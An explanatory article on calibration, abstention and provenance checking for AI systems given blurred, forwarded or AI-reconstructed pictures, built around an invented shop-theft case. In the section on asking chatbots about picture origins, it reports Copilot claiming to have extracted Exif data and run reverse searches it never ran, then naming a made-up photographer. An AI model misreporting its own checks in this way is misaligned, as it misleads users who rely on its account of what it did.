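# Calibration and abstention when AI inputs are reconstructions or secondhand copies

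## Copies, reconstructions and the measures of confidence

AI systems that answer questions about a person, a contract or a street scene often receive only a screenshot, a photograph compressed by a messaging app, or a drawing made from memory. Whether people can rely on the answers depends partly on calibration, which is how closely the confidence attached to answers matches how often they are right. It also depends on abstention, which means declining to conclude when the evidence is too weak to support an answer. Most of the measures come from machine learning. Much of the experience with poor evidence comes from police work and eyewitness research, where people argued over sketches and bad photographs long before computers could read them.

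### A theft and four pictures

In an invented case, a man steals a phone from a shop counter at dusk. The owner exports one frame from the ceiling camera's recording, in which the thief's face is a blurred patch, and sends it to a neighbour. The neighbour forwards it through a messaging app that shrinks and recompresses pictures. A customer who stood near the door describes the man to a police artist, who draws him. Someone who wants a more lifelike picture gives the drawing to an image generator, which produces a sharp colour portrait. A user then gives an AI system the exported frame, the forwarded copy, the drawing and the portrait, and asks who the man is.

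The still and the forwarded copy lost information because blur mixed neighbouring points of the face together and compression discarded fine detail, but what remains comes from light that reached the camera from the man. The sketch depends on what the customer noticed and remembered, and on the artist, who had to draw a nose whether or not the customer remembered one. Although the portrait looks more like a photograph than the other three pictures, it is the furthest removed from the man, because the generator invented pores, eye colour and the fall of the hair, which no witness had reported.

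The *source* is the person, scene, document or original recording that a question is about, so it can change with the question. For "who is this?" the source is the man, and for "has anyone altered this frame?" it is the camera's recording. A *copy* is a record derived from an earlier record, such as a screenshot, a photocopy or a re-saved photograph. The exported still and its forwarded version are both copies. A *reconstruction* is an input in which a person or a model filled in missing content. The sketch is a reconstruction, and the portrait is a reconstruction made from another reconstruction. An AI-sharpened version of the still would also be a reconstruction, although it began as a recording, because a model would have supplied the new detail. *Degradation* is the loss of information between source and input, through blur, low light, compression, distance or forgetting.

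*Provenance* is where an input came from and what people or programs have done to it. A picture file does not reliably carry that history. Anthropic's *Vision*, the company's guide to how its Claude models handle images, states that Claude receives no metadata from the pictures users send and cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated. The guide also warns that lossy compression can introduce artifacts that hurt performance, especially after several passes, as tends to happen with forwarded copies. Unless the user explains where the four pictures came from, the model has to judge them by appearance, which favours the portrait.

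### What the picture shows, what the man looked like, who he was

Suppose the portrait shows a scar through the left eyebrow. A model can report with near certainty that the input shows a scar, and be right. That doesn't establish what the source was like, because the customer may have mentioned a scar or the generator may have made one out of a stray pencil line. Even if the thief did have a scar, that wouldn't establish his identity, because the model still wouldn't know how many men in the neighbourhood have one.

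Ordinary language doesn't separate these questions. "The man has a scar" can describe the portrait or the thief, and a reader who asked about the thief will assume it describes him. Documents can be misread in the same way. A photocopied invoice may plainly show 1,300 where the original had 1,800, and neither figure establishes who issued it.

The separation also matters for measurement, because every measure of confidence needs a rule for what counts as a right answer. A tester who marks the model's descriptions against the picture will learn how far to trust its confidence about pictures, but not its confidence about the thief. To check claims about the thief, the tester needs cases where the truth about the thief is known independently of the picture.

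### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence comes in two forms. *Stated confidence* is the number or phrase a model puts in its answer, such as "about 80%" or "probably". *Internal confidence* is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens, or word fragments, that make up its answer. The measures below apply to both, once phrases are converted to numbers.

Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, a study of models that choose among options and return a probability, defines calibration as a conditional probability:

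P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c

A system is calibrated if, at practically every level of confidence it gives, that percentage of its answers is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Brom stresses that calibration is a property of groups of predictions and can't show whether any single answer is right. If a calibrated system gives 80% confidence that "this is the same man", the answer belongs to a group of which four fifths are right, but it could still be one of the wrong ones.

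The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence (Brom uses 15 bins of equal width), takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to its answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The measured calibration gap depends on where the tester draws the bins, and it is too high when bins contain few answers. If a bin contains five answers given at 90% confidence, the closest possible accuracies are 80% and 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated system shows a gap of at least ten points.

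A system can also have a low ECE when its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model attaches 90% confidence to each of 100 answers about shop pictures and gets 90 of them right. All the answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.90, so the ECE is 0. But the confidence scores can't help anyone withhold the ten wrong answers, because all 100 answers have the same score.

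What the model lacks is *discrimination*, the capacity of a confidence signal to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The common measure is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

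Here C⁺ is the confidence of the right answer and C⁻ is that of the wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. In the example, 90 right and 10 wrong answers make 900 pairs. All are ties, so the AUROC is 450 ÷ 900, or 0.5.

A model can also rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a model that gives every negative case a score just under 0.5 and every positive case a score just over it. The scores separate the cases perfectly, but nearly every score is about 50 percentage points from its calibrated value. AUROC doesn't reflect this error because it depends only on the order of the scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for that reason, since models' stated confidence is often on the wrong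 scale but can still rank answers well.

Ranking is what a system needs for *selective prediction*, which means answering only when confidence reaches a threshold, written τ. Two numbers describe the outcome. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those cases:

coverage(τ) = P(C ≥ τ)

selective risk(τ) = P(answer is wrong | C ≥ τ)

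For the model that always reports 90% confidence, any threshold up to 90% gives full coverage and a selective risk of 10%, and any higher threshold gives no answers. Withholding twenty answers at random would leave the expected error rate among the remaining eighty at 10%.

Two more invented systems show what a useful signal changes. Each answers the same 100 questions as the first, and each gets 90 right.

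| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence given | 90% on all 100 | 95% on 80 answers, 70% on 20 | 60% on 80 answers, 50% on 20 |
| Right answers | 90 | 76 of the 80, 14 of the 20 | 76 of the 80, 14 of the 20 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.186 |
| After withholding the 20 less confident answers | no such group | coverage 80%, selective risk 5% | coverage 80%, selective risk 5% |

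System B halves its error rate by withholding a fifth of its answers. System C can do the same by withholding answers below 55% confidence, although a user who took its numbers at face value would think it was right only slightly more than half the time. Anyone with a record of C's past answers could correct its numbers by relabelling 60% as 95% and 50% as 70%. Relabelling can't correct System A, because A gives the same number to answers that differ in reliability, and relabelling would change them all in the same way.

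The Brier score in the table is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains that the score reflects calibration and discrimination together, so it is a fair overall measure but doesn't show which of the two is responsible for a bad result. C's bad score, for example, comes entirely from the scale of its confidence values.

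Selective prediction trades off two kinds of mistake, giving a wrong answer and withholding a right one. Raising the threshold for answering usually reduces the number of wrong answers and never increases coverage. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

Averages over mixed inputs can also hide miscalibration within groups, and this is likely to happen with secondhand pictures. Suppose System A gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, 50 about sharp photographs and 50 about forwarded copies, and gets 49 of the first group and 41 of the second right. The total is still 90 and the ECE is still 0, but the model is underconfident by eight points on the photographs and overconfident by eight on the copies. Brom notes more generally that a low overall ECE can conceal badly calibrated groups. For someone with a forwarded copy, the relevant figure is the 82% accuracy on forwarded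 copies.

### Better models and better evidence

A model may fail on the still because it is bad at reading blurred faces, in which case a better model could remove the doubt. It may also fail because the blur erased the details that distinguish one face from another, and then only better evidence could remove the doubt.

Machine learning researchers usually call uncertainty that comes from the model's own limits *epistemic* and uncertainty that comes from noisy or ambiguous data *aleatoric*. In *FUSE*, Zhang and Carlone (2026) apply this distinction to vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They treat visually ambiguous regions and underspecified questions as sources of aleatoric uncertainty, and a model's weak knowledge as a source of epistemic uncertainty.

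Brom states precisely how evidence limits accuracy. For an input x, let m(x) be the probability of the most probable answer, given everything x contains. No decision method, whichever cases it answers, can have an accuracy above the average of m(x) over those cases. If the still leaves navy and black equally probable for the thief's jacket, m is 0.5, and the best possible model will be right about half the time on such jackets. A better threshold cannot improve accuracy on these jackets, because it only selects which cases to answer and adds no information to them. According to Brom, the ceiling can be raised in two ways, by adding information to the input or by asking a coarser question. The same still may make it nearly certain that the jacket was dark.

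Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be the irreducible kind, but *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes one school that calls uncertainty irreducible if no model *of the chosen class* could remove it, and another that objects if a better-suited class could. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can sometimes resolve what a simpler one treats as noise. For example, a model that ignores the tint of the shop's lamps treats the jacket's colour as varying at random from frame to frame, while a model that estimates the tint may recover part of the colour from the same pixels. One model's failure to recover information is therefore not enough to show that the information is lost.

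Whether more data reduces uncertainty depends on where the data comes from. A much-cited definition by Kendall and Gal describes epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Young (2026) disputes this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, using a counterexample with one hidden coin flip and two regions. In region 0, the labels are random and unrelated to the coin. In region 1, the label equals the result of the coin flip. A learner that must predict a label in region 1 learns nothing about it from a million examples in region 0, but a single example from region 1 removes all the uncertainty. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from elsewhere removes.

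The shop camera example can have the same structure. If the camera's resolution is too coarse for a scar to leave any trace, more frames from it can't show whether the man has one, and neither can training the model on thousands of similar frames. One sharp photograph of him taken that week would answer the question. But if the scar leaves a faint trace in each frame, combining more frames may reveal it.

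Degraded inputs can also cause *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a system was built or tuned on and those it now receives. Suppose developers adjusted a model's confidence on clear photographs and users then send it forwarded stills. The possible answers are the same, but the pictures have changed, so the model's confidence may no longer match its accuracy. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, describe how conventional image classifiers typically lose accuracy under such shift while their confidence stays high. They distinguish this from concept shift, in which the right answer lies outside the model's known set of answers. A request to pick the thief from six photographs, none of which shows him, comes close to concept shift. For vision-language models, it is hard to determine which inputs count as shifted, because their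 vast training data very likely included many kinds of blurred pictures. Wang and Nalisnick add that a corrupted picture can involve both shift and inherent noise. Training a model on more forwarded stills might reduce the shift, but it would not restore the detail that compression removed.

### Abstention and policy refusal

A system can give the same reply, "I can't say who this is", for two different reasons. One is *abstention*, which means declining to conclude because the evidence does not support an answer well enough. The other is *policy refusal*, which means declining because a rule forbids the answer, whatever the evidence.

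Naming a stranger from a photograph is the standard example of a request that a model refuses because of a rule, rather than because its evidence is weak. Anthropic's guide states that Claude refuses to name people in images, and refers readers to the company's usage policy. The guide lists this rule among Claude's limitations, beside a warning that Claude may make mistakes with low-quality or very small pictures, which is a limit on ability. OpenAI (2025), in its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour, forbids answering requests for private or sensitive information about people even where that information is available online, so better evidence would not make an answer permissible. A model may well be capable of doing what such a rule forbids. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reported in 2023 that GPT-4's image feature could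 identify public figures, and that OpenAI was holding back face recognition because of laws requiring consent for the use of biometric data.

Users can usually tell whether a system was abstaining or following a privacy rule by giving it a better picture. If they replace the blurred still with a passport-quality photograph of the same man and add a labelled set of photographs for comparison, a system that was abstaining has grounds to answer, but one that was following a privacy rule will still decline.

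Researchers define abstention differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as any refusal to answer a query, including refusals that protect privacy or safety. Its scheme scores a request on whether the question is answerable, on the model's confidence, and on agreement with human values, and a zero on any of these is enough for full abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test collection of unanswerable questions, excludes refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright and includes only questions that nobody could answer definitively from what the model has received. The broad definition suits a designer deciding when a chatbot should decline to answer. The narrow one is better for degraded evidence, because a measure of abstention should depend on the evidence. A system that refuses to name anybody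 will decline to identify every blurred face in a test, and counting those refusals as abstentions would wrongly imply that it declined because of the blur.

A system can abstain from only part of a question. Kirichenko and colleagues count partial answers as abstention, and they distinguish questions with no known answer from questions whose context lacks a key detail. Their example of the second kind is an owner who asks for a dog's dose of a medicine prescribed per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. The shop example is still a case of missing context. A system can report that the jacket was dark, decline to say who wore it, and ask for the original recording.

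Both reasons for declining can apply to one request, as when the user submits the AI portrait and asks for a name. A reply that mentions only the privacy rule is accurate, but it lets the user believe that the portrait could identify the thief.

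## Establishing how an input was made

Knowing that a model is right about 82% of forwarded copies helps only someone who knows that the picture is a forwarded copy. A user can try to find out by asking for the original, reading the metadata, searching for earlier versions, looking for traces of recompression, screenshotting or generation, and recording who did what to the file. Most of this has to happen outside the chat, because uploading a picture can remove the information needed, as it does with Claude. *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a similar loss, in which a file's provenance record passed OpenAI's public checker but the file seemed to reach the chat as bare image data.

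### The original and its metadata

In the shop case, asking for the original takes a few messages. The owner can export the recording again, with the frames before and after the still. The artist may have notes of what the customer said, and whoever made the portrait may have kept the instructions given to the generator. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the manual for its checking service, also advises going back to the original file where possible, since compression, cropping, screenshots and format conversion can erase or weaken the signals a checker detects. The request can fail if the recorder has overwritten the footage, or if people call the oldest file they have "the original".

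Cameras and phones usually write the time, the device and sometimes the location into a picture file, in a format called Exif. These fields can show that a file came from a certain model of phone, or that an editing program saved it later. But they are unsigned, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, warns that anyone can easily edit unsigned metadata. A camera clock can also be wrong. An Exif date two days after the theft is a reason to question the owner, and a matching date only mildly supports the owner's account.

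### Signed provenance records

*Content Credentials* are meant to make such records harder to falsify. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. A camera, editing program or image generator writes a *manifest*, a list of statements about where the picture came from and how it was edited. The software ties the manifest to the picture with a hash, a short code computed from the image data, and signs the manifest with a private key. A validator program later recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If someone has changed the protected data, the codes no longer match.

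A valid record therefore shows that a particular signer made certain statements and that the protected data has not changed since. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can't reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene was real. If someone uses a signing camera to photograph the AI portrait on a screen, the record can be valid even though the man's face is invented.

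The signing system has its own weaknesses. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard and found that an attacker could replace a record's timestamp without detection. They were also able to change the location in a picture from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, because the phone stores it in a part of the file that the signature doesn't cover. A photographer had shown how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator reported the signature as valid and another as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. Records can also expire. A picture from an Arizona government pilot passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though the file hadn't changed.

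Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the system for journalism or legal evidence. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded the C2PA, are more hopeful about records signed in secure conditions, especially if an invisible watermark lets a checker find a lost record. But they agree that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high confidence unless its hardware protects the signing process. A signed frame from the shop's ceiling camera would deserve more trust than an Exif date, but its time and location would still need other evidence to support them.

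### When the record is missing

Most pictures have no such record, and many that have one lose it when they are copied or shared. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths remove it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). C2PA's own security document states that the standard offers no protection against complete removal. SoftwareSeni's *Durable Content Credentials*, a software company's blog post, lists WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and X among the services that strip records and LinkedIn among those that keep them, but adds that this varies with the type of upload. The neighbour's forwarded copy would probably have arrived without a record even if the still had one.

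C2PA records were rare in mid-2026. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running count by the news industry's metadata standards body, reports them in 15 of the 6,845 images that its crawler fetched from websites, or 0.22%. Thirteen of the 15 records were valid, one had expired, and one no longer matched its image, which typically means that a delivery network had re-encoded the file. Four of the 15 images were on IPTC's own site.

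The value of a missing record depends on how likely a genuine picture was to arrive with one. Let *s* be the share of genuine pictures that get a record, and *d* the share of those records that survive the handling in question, which Jia and colleagues call durability. If fakes never have a record, then

P(no record | fake) ÷ P(no record | genuine) = 1 ÷ (1 − s × d)

This is a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the finding is if the picture is fake than if it is genuine. Multiplying the earlier odds of fakery by this ratio gives the new odds. If genuine pictures have records as rarely as the images in IPTC's count, *s* × *d* is 0.0022 and the ratio is 1.002, so a 30% probability of fakery stays at 30%. If instead a news agency signs 95% of its photographs and delivers them untouched, the ratio for a supposed agency photograph without a record is 20, and the same 30%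 rises to about 90%. If the photograph came through an app that strips every record, *d* is zero and the missing record doesn't change the odds.

Fakes sometimes have records too, which lowers the ratio further. OpenAI had signed six of the 15 records in IPTC's count, more than any other signer. Where image generators sign their output and most cameras don't, a missing record is actually slight evidence that a picture is genuine. But the World Privacy Forum warned in 2025 that a missing record can lower trust. People can have good reasons to leave a record out. Masnick (2026) describes a filmmaker who wants to leak footage anonymously, but her editing software has her name and email address.

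A missing "AI-generated" label on social media is also weak evidence that an image or video wasn't made with AI. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026) describes an audit in which a journalist posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label them. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. TikTok labelled about a third, and Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reported that TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) explains that incompatible formats are part of the problem. Meta's generator writes its disclosure into ordinary photo metadata, which LinkedIn ignores, while Instagram seems to read that metadata and ignore C2PA manifests.

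Missing provenance records may become more informative under a California law described by Young and colleagues. The law requires large platforms to keep and display standard provenance data where technically feasible from January 2027, and camera makers to offer it on new devices from 2028.

### Earlier versions and traces in the picture

A reverse image search can turn up an older, larger or uncropped version of a picture, sometimes with a caption and the photographer's name. It can also disprove a claim, since a photograph published in 2022 can't show yesterday's theft. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) explains that these tools turn a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and look for matches in a database. A search fails if the picture has never been online, as with the still from the shop, so the lack of a match is almost no evidence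 of whether a picture is genuine.

A picture may contain traces of how people handled it. JPEG compression works on blocks of eight by eight pixels, and repeated saving can leave visible block edges or smeared texture. A screenshot often has the exact dimensions of a phone display, or a strip of battery and clock icons along the top. These traces show that the file is a copy, though later resizing can hide them. Nearly every forwarded picture is a copy, so the traces are not a sign of deceit.

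Traces of AI generation are harder to find in copies. Automatic detectors look for statistical patterns that generators leave behind, and recapturing a picture, for example by photographing a screen, can destroy them. Jia and colleagues report that one detector correctly classified 79.4% of a test collection but only 1.4% of the re-digitised fakes. Even a good detector produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. In their example, 1% of pictures are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of genuine pictures. Only about 48% of the flagged pictures are synthetic.

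Finding a watermark is more reliable evidence than failing to find one. Google's SynthID, which OpenAI now also uses, hides a signal in an image's pixels. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that such a mark can survive changes that destroy metadata, including screenshots, but that a negative result from OpenAI's tool is inconclusive. The image may come from another company's generator or an older model, or the copy may be too damaged for the tool to read the watermark. The European Broadcasting Union's guide to detectors (EBU, 2026) reports that Google's checker missed a Google-made image when someone photographed it on a screen. It also cites a Reuters analysis in which Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped.

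California and the EU have required generator companies to offer public detectors since August 2, 2026. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of the 13 companies examined that month seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one detector recognised every image from its own company's generator. A user checking the portrait should therefore first ask which generator made it, then run that company's tool on the original file.

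### Asking a chatbot where a picture came from

The CJR article reports that in mid-2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven chatbots on ten published news photographs by professional photojournalists. The chatbots were two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Researchers asked them whether each photograph was real, who took it, where and when. Of 280 queries, 14 (5%) produced an answer with the correct location, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, with fully correct answers just over a quarter of the time.

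The task was easier than the shop case because an ordinary reverse image search could lead to the published photographs. But most of the chatbots described the picture in words and searched for that description. One mistook a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, because the same description fitted both. Grok placed a Valencia flood in Venice after giving too much weight to a passer-by's "Venice Beach" shirt. A wrong location often also led to a wrong date and photographer.

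Every chatbot called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high mislabeled six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph from Gaza partly because it had found no published copy, mistakenly treating the failed search as evidence. Sometimes a chatbot gave opposite verdicts on a downloaded photograph and a screenshot of it, so at least one verdict had to be wrong.

Copilot also invented a provenance report. Given a screenshot of a photograph from an earthquake in Myanmar, it claimed to have extracted Exif data, which the screenshot didn't contain, and to have run three reverse image searches. It concluded that "John Smith" had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. A chatbot's description of its checks is therefore not evidence that it ran them, so a user needs the tool's own output or a link to the matching picture.

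Chatbots can still supply leads, such as the wording on an out-of-focus sign. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports an August 2025 trial in which the investigative group Bellingcat asked models to locate its own holiday photographs. GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high, although it had done better in the Tow Center's test. One possible reason is that GPT-5 sometimes ran real image searches, which help much more with famous news photographs than with private snapshots.

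The Tow Center used only genuine photographs, so its test couldn't show how often chatbots accept fakes. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025), a November report for the news agency AFP, describes cases in which they did. Google's AI Mode called a picture of a fugitive Philippine politician authentic, though the picture's creator had made it with Google's own image generator. Gemini and Copilot also accepted a protest picture that AFP traced to Gemini. These are individual cases, so they don't provide an error rate.

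These results are all for 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. The closest tests from 2026 use different material. In January, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three chatbots for *AI Fools Itself*, a report for the ratings company NewsGuard. They asked each chatbot two questions about each of 20 videos from OpenAI's generator Sora. After the testers removed the visible watermarks, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-made in 95% of answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. With the watermarks in place, the failure rates were 30%, 7.5% and zero. The testers counted a refusal to answer as a failure, although "I can't tell" is the right answer when a chatbot can't identify whether a video is AI-made. OpenAI told them that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, but its answers disclosed this in only 2.5% of the tests.

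The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began a longer trial in February 2026. Its reporters put neutral questions about circulating claims to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing their own fact checks, and recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a broken aircraft window as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated, and repeated the error after Full Fact had published a correction. The report doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from it either.

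OpenAI replied that Full Fact had used its developer interface rather than the ordinary ChatGPT, and had sent links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The second objection matters because a model that never received the picture can't have examined it. Google said the test used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But by then Full Fact's corrections were online, where Gemini could find them. X, whose chatbot is Grok, didn't reply.

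### The written chain and the remaining doubt

Whatever the checks turn up, the user should write it down beside each file, including who supplied each piece of information. For the four pictures the notes might look like this:

| Input | Handling, as far as anyone knows | Basis | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported still | camera, recorder, export by the owner | the owner's account and a second export | whether the recorder's clock was right |
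| Forwarded copy | still, neighbour's phone, messaging app | the neighbour's account and comparison with the still | whether anyone "enhanced" it on the way |
| Sketch | customer's memory, description, drawing | the artist's notes | which features the customer really remembered |
| AI portrait | sketch, image generator | the generator's watermark, if it survives | what instructions the generator received |

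Suppose the still is no longer available, and the neighbour can't remember whether the phone's AI sharpening was on. The user wants to know whether the thief's jacket had a logo. From the neighbour's habits, the user puts the probability of a faithful copy at 70% and of an AI-altered one at 30%. On questions like this, the model has been right 95% of the time with faithful copies and 40% of the time with altered ones, where the logo may be the software's invention. The right confidence is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by the probabilities:

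0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.785

Giving 0.95 would mean assuming that the copy is faithful, and giving 0.40 would mean assuming that it isn't.

The weights are often guesses themselves. If *w* is the probability of a faithful copy, confidence is 0.40 + 0.55*w*, so an error of ten percentage points in *w* moves the result by 5.5 points:

| Probability of a faithful copy | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
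|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.675 | 0.730 | 0.785 | 0.840 | 0.895 |

Doubt about the weight *w* doesn't always lower confidence. If the user thinks 0.50 and 0.90 are equally likely, the average is still 0.70 and confidence in this one answer is still 0.785. If the user suspects that 0.70 was too high and settles on an average of 0.60, confidence falls to 0.730. The doubt matters more with a hundred pictures from the same neighbour. Expected accuracy is again 78.5%, but long-run accuracy would be either 67.5% or 89.5%, and the errors would not average out.

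The input may also fit neither description, such as a picture of a different man. If the user assigns a 65% probability to a faithful copy, 25% to an altered one and 10% to something else on which the model's accuracy is unknown, confidence lies between 0.718, if the model is always wrong in the unknown cases, and 0.818, if it is always right.

A further check can change the weights. If a detector that catches 90% of altered pictures and wrongly flags 1% of faithful ones finds nothing, the probability of alteration drops from 30% to about 4%. Confidence then rises to 0.93, provided that the system's accuracy on altered pictures and on faithful ones doesn't depend on the detector's result. If compression has left the detector able to catch only 10% of altered pictures, the same negative result lowers the probability of alteration only to 28%, and confidence rises only to 0.80. Finding out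 for certain whether the sharpening was on would replace the 0.785 with 0.95 or 0.40, which could decide whether the system should answer at all.

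## What a reconstruction adds and what it cannot restore

A program that sharpens the neighbour's forwarded copy receives only that copy. If the sharpened version shows a logo on the thief's jacket, the logo came either from faint marks in the copy or from what the program learned from other pictures. What it learned about how jackets, faces and signs usually look is called its *prior*. The prior makes the result look like a photograph, but it contains no information about this particular jacket.

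### The data processing inequality

Let X be the source, Y a copy of it, and Z a reconstruction made from the copy. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, treat restoration as a chain, X → Y → Z, in which Z depends on the source only through the copy. For any such chain, a standard result called the *data processing inequality* holds:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

I(X;Y), the *mutual information* between source and copy, is the average number of bits by which knowing the copy reduces uncertainty about the source. Processing a copy can keep or lose information about the source but can't add any.

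Sharpening a copy can't raise the ceiling on accuracy that Brom describes, the average probability of the most probable answer. Anyone who has the copy can run the restorer on it, so sharpening the copy and then answering from the result is itself a way of answering from the copy. It therefore can't be more accurate than the best way of answering from the copy.

The AI portrait is at the end of a longer chain. If the generator received only the sketch, the portrait can't contain more information about the man than the sketch does. If someone also typed "green eyes, the customer says", the portrait contains a detail that the sketch lacks, but the typed instruction is still a better record of the customer's words than the painted eyes.

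### Two faces that blur to the same picture

Suppose only two faces could have produced the blurred patch in the still. Face A has no scar, face B has one, and both blur to the same pixels. Among the men who might have been in the shop, face A is three times as common as face B. Looking at the still doesn't help distinguish them, so the probability of A stays at 75% and the uncertainty stays at 0.81 bits.

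A restorer that always draws the more common face, A, will be wrong in a quarter of cases. Because it draws the same picture every time, its output is equally sharp whether it is right or wrong. Sharpness would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5 as a confidence signal.

Other restorers would handle the same blur differently. To compare them, count the scar as 0 when absent and 1 when present:

| Restorer | What it draws | How often it shows the wrong face | Mean squared error |
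|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the possible faces | a scar at one-quarter strength | always, since neither man looks like this | 0.1875 |
| Picks the more common face | A every time | 25% | 0.25 |
| Draws a face at random, in proportion to its probability | A in 75% of cases, B in 25% | 37.5% | 0.375 |

Of the three restorers, the averaging one has the lowest squared error and produces the least natural picture. The random restorer has the highest squared error, but it is the most realistic because its faces have scars exactly as often as real faces do.

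The 75% also depends on whose faces the restorer learned from. If face A is three times as common as the other face in the training pictures but the two are equally common around the shop, always drawing A is wrong half the time, and nothing in the output would show this.

Always picking the most likely answer can also eliminate rare values. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) demonstrates this with a signal that can be −1, 0 or 1. When noise is strong and 0 is sufficiently rarer than the other values, a restorer that always picks the most likely value never outputs 0. The paper repeats the exercise with pictures of handwritten digits, mixed with some blank ones. As noise increased, the restorer returned more and more blanks, because a blank was the most common single picture in the collection. A restorer of this kind would tend to remove unusual scars and moles,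 the features that best distinguish one person from another.

### Realism and accuracy

Blau and Michaeli proved that the conflict in the table is general. They define *distortion* as the average difference between a reconstruction and its source, E[Δ(X,Z)]. *Perceptual quality* is how closely the whole collection of reconstructions resembles the whole collection of real pictures, which they measure as a distance d between the two distributions. When the distance is zero, an observer who sees only the output can do no better than chance at telling it from a real picture. A program that ignored its input and returned random photographs of strangers would therefore have perfect perceptual quality.

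The *perception-distortion tradeoff* describes the smallest distance from realism that any restorer can reach while keeping its distortion at or below D:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_Z), subject to E[Δ(X,Z)] ≤ D

This function is convex and never rises as D grows. A restorer already at the limit can therefore make its output more realistic only by making it less accurate, and near either extreme, a small gain in one requires a large loss in the other. The result holds for every measure of distortion, so choosing a better measure of accuracy won't remove the conflict.

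For squared error, the price of realism has a ceiling. Perfect realism need never more than double the lowest achievable error, and random drawing in proportion to probability reaches perfect realism at exactly double. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the formula for the points in between, which Freirich and colleagues derived in 2021:

D(P) = D\* + (max{P\* − P, 0})²

Here P is the permitted distance from realism, D\* is the lowest achievable error, and P\* is the distance from realism of the restorer that achieves it. In the two-face case D\* and P\*² are both 0.1875, so perfect realism (P = 0) gives an error of 0.375, as in the last row of the table.

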